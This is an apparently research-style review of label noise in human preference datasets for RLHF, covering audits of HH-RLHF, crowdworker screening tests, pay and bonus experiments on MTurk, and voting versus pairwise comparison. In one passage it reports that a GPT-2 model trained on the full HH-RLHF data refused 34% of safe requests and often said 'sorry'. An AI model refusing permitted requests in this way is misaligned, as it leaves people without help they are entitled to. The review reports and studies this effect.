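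The agreement rate also depends on how many of the pairs are close in quality. Judges who always agreed when one answer was clearly better, and guessed when the two were equally good, would agree 63% of the time if 74% of the pairs were ties, and 72.6% of the time if 55% were. Anthropic's pairs were probably closer than most, because both replies came from the same model or from related ones. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) measured how similar the two answers in each pair were, and found many more near-identical pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset than in UltraFeedback, whose labels are machine-made.

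Researchers can also raise agreement without more careful labelling, by discarding labels. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Scale AI had three to five people compare each pair. Agreement on the raw labels was 0.489, on a measure that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more than small ones. The researchers then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs on which even those were far apart, which raised agreement to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average preference was close to zero raised it to 0.878.

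### Audits of the published labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* also cites Shen and colleagues as finding that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback scored below 55%, close to guessing, on the hard chat questions of a standard benchmark because the labels were noisy. Shen and colleagues were more cautious. They trained reward models on four public collections after deliberately swapping some of the labels, and compared how quickly the models' predictions drifted towards 50:50. The drift was faster for HH-RLHF and one other collection, so they suggested that there "might be" more noise in HH-RLHF to begin with. They considered most of their models too weak for a proper comparison on the hard chat questions. UltraFeedback's labels did not come from people, so careless workers can't explain a low score after training on it.

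Shen and colleagues also conclude that reward models tolerate noise well, losing little accuracy until 30 to 40% of the labels are swapped. Their figures for HH-RLHF are less reassuring, since one model kept only 78.9% of its best accuracy with 30% of the labels swapped. At that rate, a model that started at 70% accuracy would fall to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for individual labels that seemed wrong. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores across the models. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected answer scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained on the worker's label.

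They then had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs and compared its choices with the workers':

| Average gap between chosen and rejected answer | GPT-4 agreed with the worker |
|---|---|
| Most negative (500 pairs) | 16.4% |
| Close to zero | 54.4% |
| Most positive (500 pairs) | 95.6% |

Wang and colleagues then trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. Models trained on the fifth of pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than guessing, but improved when the researchers reversed the labels. Models trained on the next fifth, where the gaps were near zero, did about as well as guessing. Roughly a fifth of the pairs therefore appear to be mislabelled, and another fifth appear to be ties.

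Two papers from 2025 found that such labels affect the finished model. *RLTHF* reversed the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that did not match a model's output. A language model trained on the changed data beat a baseline 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the original labels. Most of the reversed labels were evidently wrong, though some may have been right. *Two Minds Better Than One* got better results by training a reward model only on pairs with a stable, clear preference than by using the full set.

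The most recent audit reports far fewer errors. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) showed a language model one labelled pair as an example and measured how this changed the probability it gave to the label on a similar pair. Unusual changes suggest that the two labels contradict each other. The method flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs in HH-RLHF's test set, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors, about 2% of the set. At least two of three language models agreed on 118 of them, and all three agreed on only 38.

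These counts leave out errors that the method did not flag. HH-RLHF must contain many of these, because its flagged pairs had confirmed errors only 2.2 times as often as randomly chosen pairs. When Song and colleagues repaired or removed flagged training pairs, accuracy rose by only 0.5 to 0.6% overall.

The 39% estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* is hard to compare with the others because it refers to 321,600 labels, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. The two answers in each pair may have been counted separately.

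All of these audits used language models or reward models to identify wrong labels, so they could have missed a shortcut that most workers shared. The public files contain only a chosen and a rejected conversation for each pair, with no record of who made the choice or how long it took. They therefore don't show whether an error came from MTurk or Upwork, or whether a few people made most of the errors.

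### Ties and pairs of bad answers

Wang and colleagues give an example of a pair of replies with almost no gap between them. Someone asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. Two careful people could easily choose differently without either being wrong.

Labels on such pairs still distort the reward model. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing people to choose between answers they consider tied makes the model misjudge how strong their preferences are. Suppose that 50% of people prefer answer A, 10% prefer B and 40% see no difference. Among those with a preference, A wins five to one, which gives a reward gap of 1.61. If the other 40% have to choose and split evenly, A wins by only 70 to 30, and the gap falls to 0.85. Workers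 who click at random would shrink the gap in the same way, so we can't tell forced ties from random clicking by the choices alone.

The labels with strongly negative gaps are more likely to be worker errors, because the models scored the answer the worker rejected much higher than the one the worker chose. Workers would produce such labels if they clicked carelessly or forgot whether the task was to choose the better reply or the more harmful one.

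In the harmlessness data, workers often had no good reply to choose from. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the conversations listed as the harmless choice, about 4,200. They found only 11.8% acceptable, meaning the model had declined the request or explained why it was harmful. In 44.5% the model had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were listed as the harmless choice only because the alternative was worse. Only one person read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

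Models trained on this data reproduced the failures. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the full collection, 20% of its answers contained the word "sorry" and it refused 34% of safe requests. Both figures were 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. More careful workers would not have prevented this, because they would have made the same choices between the same bad replies. The labellers for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could mark both answers as invalid, and the researchers left those judgements out of the training data.

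## Tests that admitted few workers: the summarisation study of 2022

Anthropic chose its workers by reading their conversations, while other requesters set a marked test before the paid work began. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested 200 MTurk workers this way and ended up with 12. They wanted people to evaluate summaries written by language models, not to produce training data. The workers scored summaries instead of choosing between them, but they still had to notice when a fluent text was wrong, as in preference labelling.

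### From 200 workers to 12

The test was open to workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved HITs and an approval rate of at least 99%. Zhang and colleagues ran it in four rounds of 50 people, in case the day or time affected who turned up.

Each worker first completed training that explained six qualities of a good summary, with examples, and then had to describe the task in their own words. A good summary was understandable, free of repetition, grammatical, coherent, faithful to the article and limited to its most important information. The worker then read three articles, each with a summary, and answered yes or no for each quality. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The third article included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

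Workers who passed the attention check and made at most one mistake could go on to an "endurance task" of ten HITs, which took about an hour in all. Each HIT contained an article and four summaries, which the worker scored from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. There was no pass mark, so anyone who finished joined the list of approved workers.

In the final task, workers compared machine-written summaries with a reference summary of the same article. They rated from 1 to 5 how much of the information in each machine-written summary also appeared in the reference, and vice versa.

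| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Started the endurance task | 19 |
| Finished all ten HITs | 12 |
| Finished the 30 HITs of the final task within a week | 8 |

Of the 174 people who failed the test, 62 failed the attention check. The other 112 followed its instruction but made two or more mistakes elsewhere. Three summaries with six judgements each make 18 judgements, and a worker who is right 85% of the time has only a 22% chance of making at most one mistake in 18. Of the 138 workers who passed the attention check, 19% did so. Luck alone would produce that result in a group of workers who were each right about 84% of the time. If the attention check replaced the third article's judgements, only 12 judgements counted, and the accuracy that would produce the same result is about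 77%. Real workers surely differed in ability, but a test this strict also rejects many good workers who are slightly unlucky.

The endurance task measured persistence more than care, since ten HITs are easier to finish for a worker who skips the reading. One of the 12 workers who finished it gave most of their scores in less time than it takes to read the article at 130 words a minute, which is slow for silent reading. This worker also agreed poorly with the others, and excluding this worker's scores raised the group's Krippendorff's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

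Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the tests at $514 including Amazon's fees, or $42.80 for each of the 12 workers. That total seems to assume that all 26 eligible workers did all ten endurance HITs. By the paper's counts, those workers completed 154 of a possible 260 HITs, which would reduce the cost to about $419, or $35 per worker. Either sum is small compared with the cost of a large labelling project, since 10,000 preference labels at 20 cents each cost $2,400 with the fee.

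### Agreement without correctness

The eight workers who finished the final task reached an alpha of 0.534. Zhang and colleagues gave the same task to 276 workers who had not taken the test, and those workers' alpha was 0.080, which also suggests that approval-rate filters achieved little. The comparison somewhat favours the screened workers, because each of them did all 30 HITs, while the others did two on average and had little chance to develop a consistent way of using the scales.

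The researchers then tried to improve the unscreened labels. Taking the median score of every five workers raised agreement (alpha) to 0.188. Keeping only people who had done at least three HITs and spent long enough to read the text left 25 workers and hardly changed alpha. MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the pattern of answers, gave an alpha of 0.754 at its strictest setting but left 12 of the 30 HITs without labels. At a looser setting that kept every HIT, alpha was 0.380. Testing workers first avoided paying for labels that the researchers would later throw away. Hiring pre-checked workers through CloudResearch, a company that recruits participants for researchers, gave an alpha of 0.513, nearly as high as that of the workers who passed the test.

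But the screened workers' scores were only weakly related to those of experts. On a sample of 50 questions, the rank correlation between the workers' median scores and the experts' was 0.03, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which Zhang and colleagues consider too wide for any conclusion. The individual scores in the paper's appendix suggest a weak relation rather than none. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the workers' and experts' medians is about 0.33, and the two medians are within one point of each other on 39 questions.

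Some of the remaining differences are hard to excuse. One reference summary stated that chief executives who avoid the press are rare. The machine's version was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." When asked whether the reference contained this information, the screened workers and the CloudResearch workers both gave a median score of 5, the maximum, while the experts gave it 1.

The experts' alpha on these questions was 0.52, almost the same as the workers'. Alpha measures agreement within each group, so these figures don't show which group was right. The test had compared workers with the researchers on only three summaries, and Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correctness check to the later stages.

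### Two tests for preference projects

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, screened workers on ordinary HITs. Workers rated continuations of film reviews that language models had written, with three people rating each of 600 texts. One of the researchers also completed 17 of the HITs, chosen at random. To qualify for later work, a worker had to:

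- complete at least five HITs
- disagree significantly with the other workers no more than 20% of the time
- stay within one point of the researcher's rating on any HIT they shared
- appear to have spent a reasonable time on the instructions and examples

Fifty-six workers qualified. The paper does not give the number who tried, so the pass rate is unknown. The comparison with the researcher can't have affected many of the less active workers, because if each HIT held one text, someone who did five HITs had about an 87% chance of having no texts in common with the researcher.

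The qualifying round used ratings of single texts, but the project also needed preference labels to train a reward model. Three workers compared each of 417 pairs of sentences that two models had written from given sets of words. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.28. If workers chose each side about equally often, this means they agreed 64% of the time, slightly less than the 66% in the imaginary pool where a fifth of the labels were random clicks. The labels were still useful. Ramamurthy and colleagues trained one language model with the resulting reward model and another with an automatic score. Workers preferred the first model's sentences in 682 comparisons (54%) and the second's in 587, a small but statistically significant difference.

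The test for *AlpacaFarm* (2023) was closer to the real labelling job. The researchers wanted to replace human labellers with language models in experiments, but they also needed human preference labels for comparison and trained some models on them. They gave 34 MTurk workers a test of 25 pairs of answers and admitted the 16 who agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of the pairs. Five student authors had labelled a larger set and kept 25 pairs on which a majority of them agreed. Five people choosing between two answers always produce a majority, so this rule excluded no close pairs unless the students could also declare ties.

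Someone clicking at random would pass this test 2.2% of the time. Yet the researchers later dismissed an admitted worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, the rate expected from random clicking. If seven of the 34 applicants had clicked at random, the chance of admitting at least one of them would have been about 14%. The worker more likely read the test pairs but stopped reading afterwards, although a lucky guesser or someone with unusual tastes could have produced the same figures.

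On the real pairs, a worker matched the majority vote of three others 66% of the time. If every pair had a right answer and workers made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each worker was right about 74% of the time. Part of the disagreement probably came from ties, since some answers differed only in punctuation.

Training on these labels raised the share of comparisons in which human judges preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model from 44.3% to 55.1%. However, the judging also relied on MTurk workers, who chose the longer answer 62% of the time and an answer with a list 69% of the time. A test of agreement with the researchers would not remove these preferences if the researchers shared them.

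### How much a short test can achieve

The chance of passing depends on the number of questions, the pass mark and how often the worker is right:

| Pass mark | Random clicker | Right 85% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 82% | 99% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 83% | over 99% |
| 18 of 25 | 2.2% | 97% | over 99% |

Doubling the test from 10 questions to 20, with the pass mark still at 80%, cuts the number of workers who pass by clicking at random to about a ninth. It hardly changes how many careful workers pass, because their average score is 85%, only just above the mark, and many still fall below it. Lowering the mark to 72%, as the *AlpacaFarm* test in effect did, admits nearly all the careful workers, and the extra questions still keep out most of those who click at random.

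If everyone in the imaginary pool from the first section takes the 10-question test and each admitted worker labels the same amount, the random clickers' share falls from 20% to under 2%. Accuracy rises from 78% to about 84%, close to the 85% that careful workers achieve alone. But the test also turns away 18% of the careful workers, who are no worse than those who pass.

Testing workers costs much less than buying extra labels. At 20 cents a question, plus the 40% fee for HITs with ten or more workers, the test costs $2.80 per applicant, or $4.20 for each person admitted. If that person then labels 500 pairs at 24 cents each, including the fee, the test adds 3.5% to the bill. A majority vote of three workers who passed the test is as accurate as a vote of five untested workers and costs about three-fifths as much.

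Pass rates varied widely. For *SimpleToM* (2024), a collection of stories for testing whether language models can reason about what people know, workers had to give acceptable answers on all five stories, and 19 of 100 passed. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) used a test of ten multiple-choice questions about short passages, which paid $2 plus a $1 bonus for passing, and 249 of 400 workers met the 90% threshold. Most of these 400 workers could therefore read 100 to 200 words carefully when the text contained the answer and they had a reason to find it. *Entity-Centric Query Refinement* (2022) simply ranked about 25 workers with the Masters qualification by their quiz results and hired the top five.

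### Test questions hidden in the work

Requesters could hide test questions among the real items instead of testing workers only at the start. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, did this when they had MTurk workers compare pictures. Workers saw an image, such as a necktie or a floor tile, and chose which of two others was more like it. Each HIT had 50 comparisons and took about two minutes on average.

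Many of the early answers looked random, and most of these came from a few people. The researchers then reserved 20% of the comparisons, or ten in each HIT, for test questions on which other workers had strongly agreed. They report that this greatly reduced cheating. But they also limited how many HITs one person could do in a day and required a 95% approval rate over at least 48 tasks, so the reduction can't be attributed to the test questions alone.

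If ten of every 50 questions are tests, a requester pays for 50 labels to get 40 new ones. This raises the cost of each new label by a quarter, so a 24-cent preference label would cost 30 cents. An entry test is cheaper because each worker takes it only once, but hidden questions keep checking workers after they are admitted. A worker answers ten test questions in one HIT and 20 in two, so the chances in the table above also apply here.

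The questions Tamuz and colleagues used were much easier than the rest. Two workers agreed on only 68% of randomly chosen comparisons of neckties and 65% of those of floor tiles. Requesters collecting preference labels also struggle to find pairs where the correct answer is certain. One solution is to include an obviously bad response, as Hosking and colleagues did by using responses to a different prompt.

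### What a worker could pass without reading carefully

Easy test pairs catch workers who click at random, but people who pass them can still miss most factual errors, as Hosking and colleagues' participants did. Such pairs may also reward shortcuts such as always picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is the better one in eight of ten pairs, a worker who does this will pass a test that requires eight correct answers. If it is better in only five, that worker will fail, so a requester can catch this particular shortcut by balancing the lengths.

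Workers did very well when the differences between answers were clear. For *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge answers about videos, MTurk workers compared 152 pairs in which the researchers had intended one answer to be better. The interface could underline the differences. The workers needed the Masters qualification and had to meet conditions on approval rate, experience and country. They passed all 40 attention checks, and the majority chose the intended answer in 147 pairs. The study evaluated the benchmark and had no group without the Masters requirement, so the clear pairs and the underlining may explain the result more than the choice of workers does.

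Researchers can also write test questions whose right answer is a tie. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a study on CrowdFlower, another site for small paid tasks, in which people said which of two rules they found more plausible. The two rules in each test question had the same conditions in a different order, so participants should have had no preference. They needed 70% on these questions to continue. Preference labelling studies could use near-identical answers in the same way if workers had a button for ties.

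An entry test has no effect on what people do after passing it. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement on Prolific for evaluating summaries. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed a test of 20 examples that experts had already scored. The researchers then calculated alpha after every 20 completed items and sent reminders whenever it fell below 0.70. They excluded anyone whose scores correlated below 0.60 with the other participants' scores.

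Workers who had taken a fixed test could also tell others which options to choose, and anyone who used these answers would look like an excellent worker. Hidden questions had the same weakness if the requester reused them often enough for workers to recognise them. Tamuz and colleagues generated their hidden questions automatically, so they could easily produce new ones. New questions are harder to produce for preference pairs when several people must first read each pair and agree on the answer.

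Repeated checks of agreement can remove workers who read carefully but have different tastes. Suppose a worker likes brief answers, the people who wrote the test like detailed ones, and this makes them disagree on four of the ten test pairs. The worker scores 6 out of 10 and fails. If the requester turns away everyone with this taste, agreement among the remaining workers rises, but the labels no longer show that some readers prefer brevity. Only test pairs with a mistake that anyone could verify, such as a wrong date, avoid this problem.

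### The cost to workers

Screening also took up the time of workers who were not admitted. Zhang and colleagues paid $1 for the qualification test and list the hourly wage as $2, which implies that the test took half an hour. The 174 workers who failed earned nothing more, although Zhang and colleagues state that their pay followed fair-wage standards.

Requiring a long record of approved HITs placed a heavier burden on newcomers. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, pointed out that if most requesters who paid fairly also required thousands of completed tasks, newcomers first had to do a lot of badly paid work. He estimated from workers' online discussions and the advice given to researchers that this took about two and a quarter months of full-time effort.

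Kummerfeld compared workers' qualifications with the quality of their work on two language tasks, and concluded that requesters could reduce the burden of qualifying and still collect good data. He urged them to consider alternatives to high task counts. A paid test is one alternative, because it lets newcomers show their ability directly. But requesters often used tests in addition to the old requirements. Zhang and colleagues, who cite Kummerfeld's paper in support of their entry conditions, required more than 1,000 approved HITs. Ramamurthy and colleagues required 5,000, and *SimpleToM* required 10,000.

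## What pay changed: piece rates and the workers' own account

A test can keep careless people out, but those who pass still have a reason to hurry because they are paid per HIT. The story-rating experiments paid 20 cents per HIT, so a worker who took about 52 seconds on each earned $14 an hour, while one who took 13 seconds earned $55. Doubling the reward to 40 cents would raise these wages to $28 and $111, but it would also double the extra income from hurrying, from about $42 an hour to $83.

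### What offset the reward for hurrying

Requesters could refuse to pay for bad work. If workers cared only about the lost 20 cents, a requester would have to reject three-quarters of the hurried HITs, and none of the careful ones, for the hurried and careful workers to earn the same. Rejections were far rarer. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) reports that requesters rejected only 0.6% of the roughly one million HITs whose outcome was known.

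A rejection lowered the worker's approval rate, which could shut them out of other tasks. One worker quoted in *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020), which used MTurk for an experiment, wrote that MTurk was their only income and that a rejection would hurt their chances of getting better-paid surveys. Hara and colleagues suggest that rejections may have been rare partly because workers gave up HITs to avoid them.

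This threat works only if the requester can recognise bad work. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022) cites research arguing that approval rates were probably too high, because opinions are hard to mark as right or wrong and occasional requesters had little reason to check. Most preference labels are also hard to mark as right or wrong.

A requester could also make part of the pay a bonus for correct answers to hidden test questions. But a bonus that depends on a single two-way choice still rewards hurrying. A worker who clicks at random gets only half of these questions right but finishes four times as many HITs, and so collects more than twice as many bonuses as a careful worker who is right 85% of the time.

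Longer tests work better. Suppose the requester pays 5 cents per HIT, plus a bonus of 18.6 cents per HIT to anyone who gets at least 16 of 20 hidden questions right. At the pass rates calculated earlier, 83% for careful workers and 0.6% for random clickers, both groups would average about $14 an hour, and a slightly larger bonus would make careful work pay better. A careful worker would still cost about 20 cents per HIT, but one careful worker in six would lose most of their pay through bad luck.

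Hourly pay removes the reward for speed, and Anthropic could offer it to the labellers it hired through Upwork. But it doesn't reward care, and it requires the requester to know how long people worked, which MTurk's timers did not reliably measure.

### What the workers reported

In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) reviewed research on collecting language data through MTurk and read workers' posts on Reddit. The review covered clear instructions, payment, privacy, response quality and sensitive content. They then surveyed workers about questions the research left open.

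The researchers posted the survey on MTurk for $2.50 and expected it to take about ten minutes. They required an approval rate of 97% and at least 100 completed HITs, which is looser than usual, because they wanted to hear from workers excluded by stricter filters. They received 207 responses, all from the United States, and removed 59 as spam or incomplete. That leaves 148, although the published percentages fit a total of 152.

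The survey asked about minimum acceptable pay, the effect of bonuses on effort, false answers to personal questions, time limits, and which entry conditions seemed unreasonable. The lowest hourly pay respondents would accept averaged $13.72, with a median of $12.

Huang and colleagues conclude that workers preferred reliable, reasonable pay to uncertain, very high pay. But they did not ask workers to choose between the two, so the conclusion rests on written comments. One worker explained that very high rates made people rush to finish as many HITs as possible before others took them all. Faster workers do get more of the HITs. If one worker takes 13 seconds per HIT and another takes 52, the faster one completes four-fifths of a batch they share. A limit on HITs per worker, such as the 20 pairs that Wu and Aji allowed, reduces this advantage.

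When asked what would encourage them to put in more effort, 73.0% of workers chose bonuses and 49.3% chose higher pay. Some commented that a bonus motivated them only if they trusted the requester to pay it.

Workers also complained about requesters who rejected work without giving a reason. For 40.1% of them, a requester's record of approving work affected how much effort they put in, and for 36.2% it affected whether they started a task. Huang and colleagues recommend explaining every rejection and using paid qualification tests to reduce the number of rejections needed.

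Minimum response times often failed to make workers read more. Of the respondents, 41.5% said they did other things until enough time had passed, and 22.4% said they had had work unfairly rejected for finishing too quickly.

More respondents (55.9%) called the Masters qualification unreasonable than any other entry condition. One wrote that Amazon had not granted it to anyone since 2019. If so, requesters who required it excluded everyone who had joined later, however good their work. This complaint is about fairness, and the survey did not test whether workers with the qualification labelled more accurately.

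Workers admitted giving false answers about their age (52.0%), gender (41.5%) and education (32.2%). Most said they would do so if a question felt like an invasion of privacy. Requesters therefore can't rely on workers' descriptions of themselves to know whose preferences a dataset represents.

Huang and colleagues measured what workers reported, not the quality of their labels. Workers have a reason to say that better pay improves their work, whether or not it does. The respondents were the first people to take the survey, so the sample may over-represent those who spent the most time on MTurk. The survey's examples of annotation included choosing the better of two texts, but the paper gives no separate results for that task.

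### What workers earned

Hara and colleagues measured workers' earnings using logs from a browser extension, which recorded 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% averaged more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour, but a small number of low-paying requesters posted much of the work.

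Unpaid time lowered wages further. Workers gave up 12.8% of the HITs they accepted, and these accounted for nearly a third of the recorded hours. The median time on an abandoned HIT was 28 seconds but the mean was 371, so some workers probably left a page open and walked away, which may have inflated the share of hours. Hara and colleagues corrected for workers who accepted several HITs at once, but this raised the median wage only from $1.77 to $2.11.

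These figures are hard to reconcile with Huang and colleagues' survey, in which 70.4% of respondents said they earned more on MTurk than they could elsewhere. The survey came several years later, and its respondents may have been unusually successful. Some may also have misunderstood the question. Both the survey respondents and the people who installed Hara and colleagues' extension were volunteers, so neither group necessarily represents all workers.

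### Experiments that changed the pay

In a pair of influential MTurk experiments published in 2009, Mason and Watts had workers put images in order or find words in a jumble of letters. As *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* recounts, workers who were paid more did more work, but not better work. They also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the others. However, a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

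Later experiments found that higher pay could improve quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid 1,000 MTurk workers 50 cents each to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words. The researchers had added 20 spelling mistakes to each article. Some workers received an extra dollar unconditionally, while others received it only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. Both groups found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than workers who were offered no bonus. But average pay was only 97 cents with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional one, so each additional mistake found cost 36 cents instead of 77.

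Fear of rejection also seems to have improved the work. When the researchers guaranteed the basic 50 cents to anyone who found at least one mistake, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes. The size of the bonus also mattered, since an offer of 5 cents had little or no effect.

Ho and colleagues tested three other tasks:

| Task | Higher pay without conditions | Bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
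| Proofreading | better | better |
| Spotting differences between images | better | better still |
| Transcribing handwriting | no such group | little or no effect |
| Transcribing speech | no such group | no significant effect |

They suggest that bonuses help when extra effort improves the result. Workers who spent longer did better in the first two tasks, but time and accuracy were not significantly related in the transcription tasks. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, and the speakers' accents were so heavy that trying harder may not have helped.

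Ho and colleagues also offer an explanation for the earlier results. The tasks in those studies were easy, or the instructions had already given workers an idea of what was expected. The workers in Ho and colleagues' study did not know how much they had to do to get paid, so they may have tried harder when they had more to lose.

More effort can improve a preference label when one answer contains a mistake that a closer reading would reveal, as in proofreading. It won't help workers who lack the knowledge to recognise a false claim, as with transcribing a heavy accent. If two answers are equally good, paying more can't get the requester a better label. Ho and colleagues recommend a small trial at a fixed price to see whether people who take longer do better. For preference labels, the requester would have to compare workers' times on the same pairs of answers, since people also slow down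 when a choice is difficult.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) compared the effects of pay and instructions in another experiment, *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*. They paid 307 people £4.50 each to label images, and offered some of them another £3 for accuracy. The bonus raised accuracy by about 3%, while precise rules raised it by 14% compared with vague guidelines. Clear rules were therefore the cheaper way to improve accuracy. But precise rules are easier to write for classifying images than for deciding which of two essays is better.

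*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studied bonuses for preference labelling. In its mathematical model, workers choose how much care to take, and the company pays a bonus if their answers to test questions suggest they took enough. Because workers adapt their effort to the test, adding test questions helps much less than in ordinary statistical testing. The model implies that test questions should have very certain answers and look like the normal questions. In experiments on Prolific, such questions revealed people's behaviour better than the usual attention checks. These experiments compared kinds of question rather than levels of pay, so they don't show how much a pay rise improves preference labels.

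Bonuses can also distort preference labels. *Designing Incentives Inexpert Human Raters* found that MTurk workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. In preference labelling, such a bonus would encourage workers with unusual tastes to hide them, and the data would lose as much information as if the requester had dismissed those workers.

### Whether low pay caused the careless work

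Low pay may lead to careless work by encouraging workers to rush. Someone making $2 an hour has to work more than three times as fast to reach the federal minimum wage. Workers also saw poor pay as a sign of a bad requester. Huang and colleagues quote a worker who wrote that workers were unlikely to take a survey seriously if the requester didn't, for example by paying poorly. The proofreading results support the link between low pay and poor work, because higher pay alone produced better work.

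The story-rating experiments count against the idea that low pay makes workers hurry. Workers going at the expected speed would have earned roughly seven times the median wage, slightly more than the average minimum that Huang and colleagues' respondents would accept, yet many still hurried. They may have learned to hurry on badly paid tasks, but the researchers did not vary the pay, so their results can't show whether it affected workers' speed.

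Others hold that higher pay increases the amount of work but not its quality, as Mason and Watts found. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, which compared volunteers with paid workers on a difficult task, reports that requesters can use financial incentives to get faster but lower-quality work. This seems the more likely outcome for preference labels if the requester has no test questions, because workers then have little reason to think anyone will notice a hurried choice. If the requester does check the work, higher pay gives workers more to lose by rushing.

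The case for fair pay does not depend on whether higher pay improves the labels, because a person who spends an hour reading has done an hour's work either way. A bonus can also improve the labels and still be unfair, as it would be to the one in six careful workers who failed the 20-question test by bad luck. Fowler and colleagues cite a survey of more than 4,000 US workers, who generally valued the flexibility of the work and did not find it stressful. But Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, writes that she worked full-time on MTurk after an illness forced her to work from home, and had no meaningful choice about accepting low pay.

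## Acceptable or not: simple votes against detailed feedback

Requesters set the question as well as the pay, and workers in a hurry may answer a simple question more accurately than a complicated one. To judge a language model's answers, a requester could ask for:

- an acceptability vote, a yes or no on whether a single answer is good enough
- a pairwise preference label, a choice between two answers to the same prompt
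- scores on several qualities, like the four ratings in the story experiments
- marked or written criticism, in which the worker highlights mistakes, explains them or rewrites the answer

A vote and a preference label both take one click, but only the vote records whether an answer is good enough. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a pair is often just better than the alternative. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund et al., 2025) notes that people often prefer granular feedback to binary because it is more informative. The extra detail only helps if workers produce it carefully.

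Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers that evaluated generated text. Of these, 24 used five-point scales, 23 ranked outputs against each other, and fewer used pass-or-fail votes.

### Why votes might suit hurried workers

A worker who votes reads one answer instead of two. The rule can also fit in a sentence, such as "Say yes if the answer gives the right date and contains nothing false", so workers have fewer instructions to skip. Test questions are easy to make, because the requester can take a correct answer and change the date. The test has to include enough bad answers, because if nine in ten are acceptable, a worker who always says yes will score 90%.

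Collecting several votes on the same item is also cheap. If each vote is right 78% of the time, like the labels from the imaginary pool in the first section, and workers make mistakes independently, a majority of three is again right about 88% of the time (0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22). This rises to about 93% for a majority of five.

Three acceptable-or-not votes on each of two answers take about as much reading as three comparisons of the pair. If only one answer is acceptable, and each vote or comparison is right 78% of the time, choosing the answer with more yes votes (and tossing a coin for ties) picks the better answer 93% of the time, compared with 88% for a majority of the three comparisons. With comparisons still at 78%, the votes do better as long as each is right more than about 73% of the time.

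Collecting more votes per answer helps much less when workers make the same mistakes. Suppose workers are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the answers, but only 30% of the time on the rest, which contain well-written falsehoods. A single vote is right 78% of the time overall. A majority of three is right only 82% of the time, and a majority of five 83%, because most workers are wrong about the same answers.

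### Agreement on right and wrong moves

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) used MTurk workers to train and evaluate IDEFICS2-8B, a model that handles images as well as text. In each game, a worker and the model saw the same ten abstract shapes in different orders. The worker knew which three to five shapes were the targets and described them in short messages, and the model selected or deselected shapes in response.

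Workers afterwards went through a sample of the games turn by turn. They marked which shapes the model should have selected or deselected, and then saw what it had actually done. Finally, they read the player's next message and judged whether the player was satisfied. To check reliability, Chen and colleagues had three workers annotate 5% of the games:

| Judgement | All three workers agreed |
|---|---|
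| Exactly which shapes to select or deselect | 65% |
| Whether the model's move was right | 85% |
| Whether the player was satisfied | 93% |

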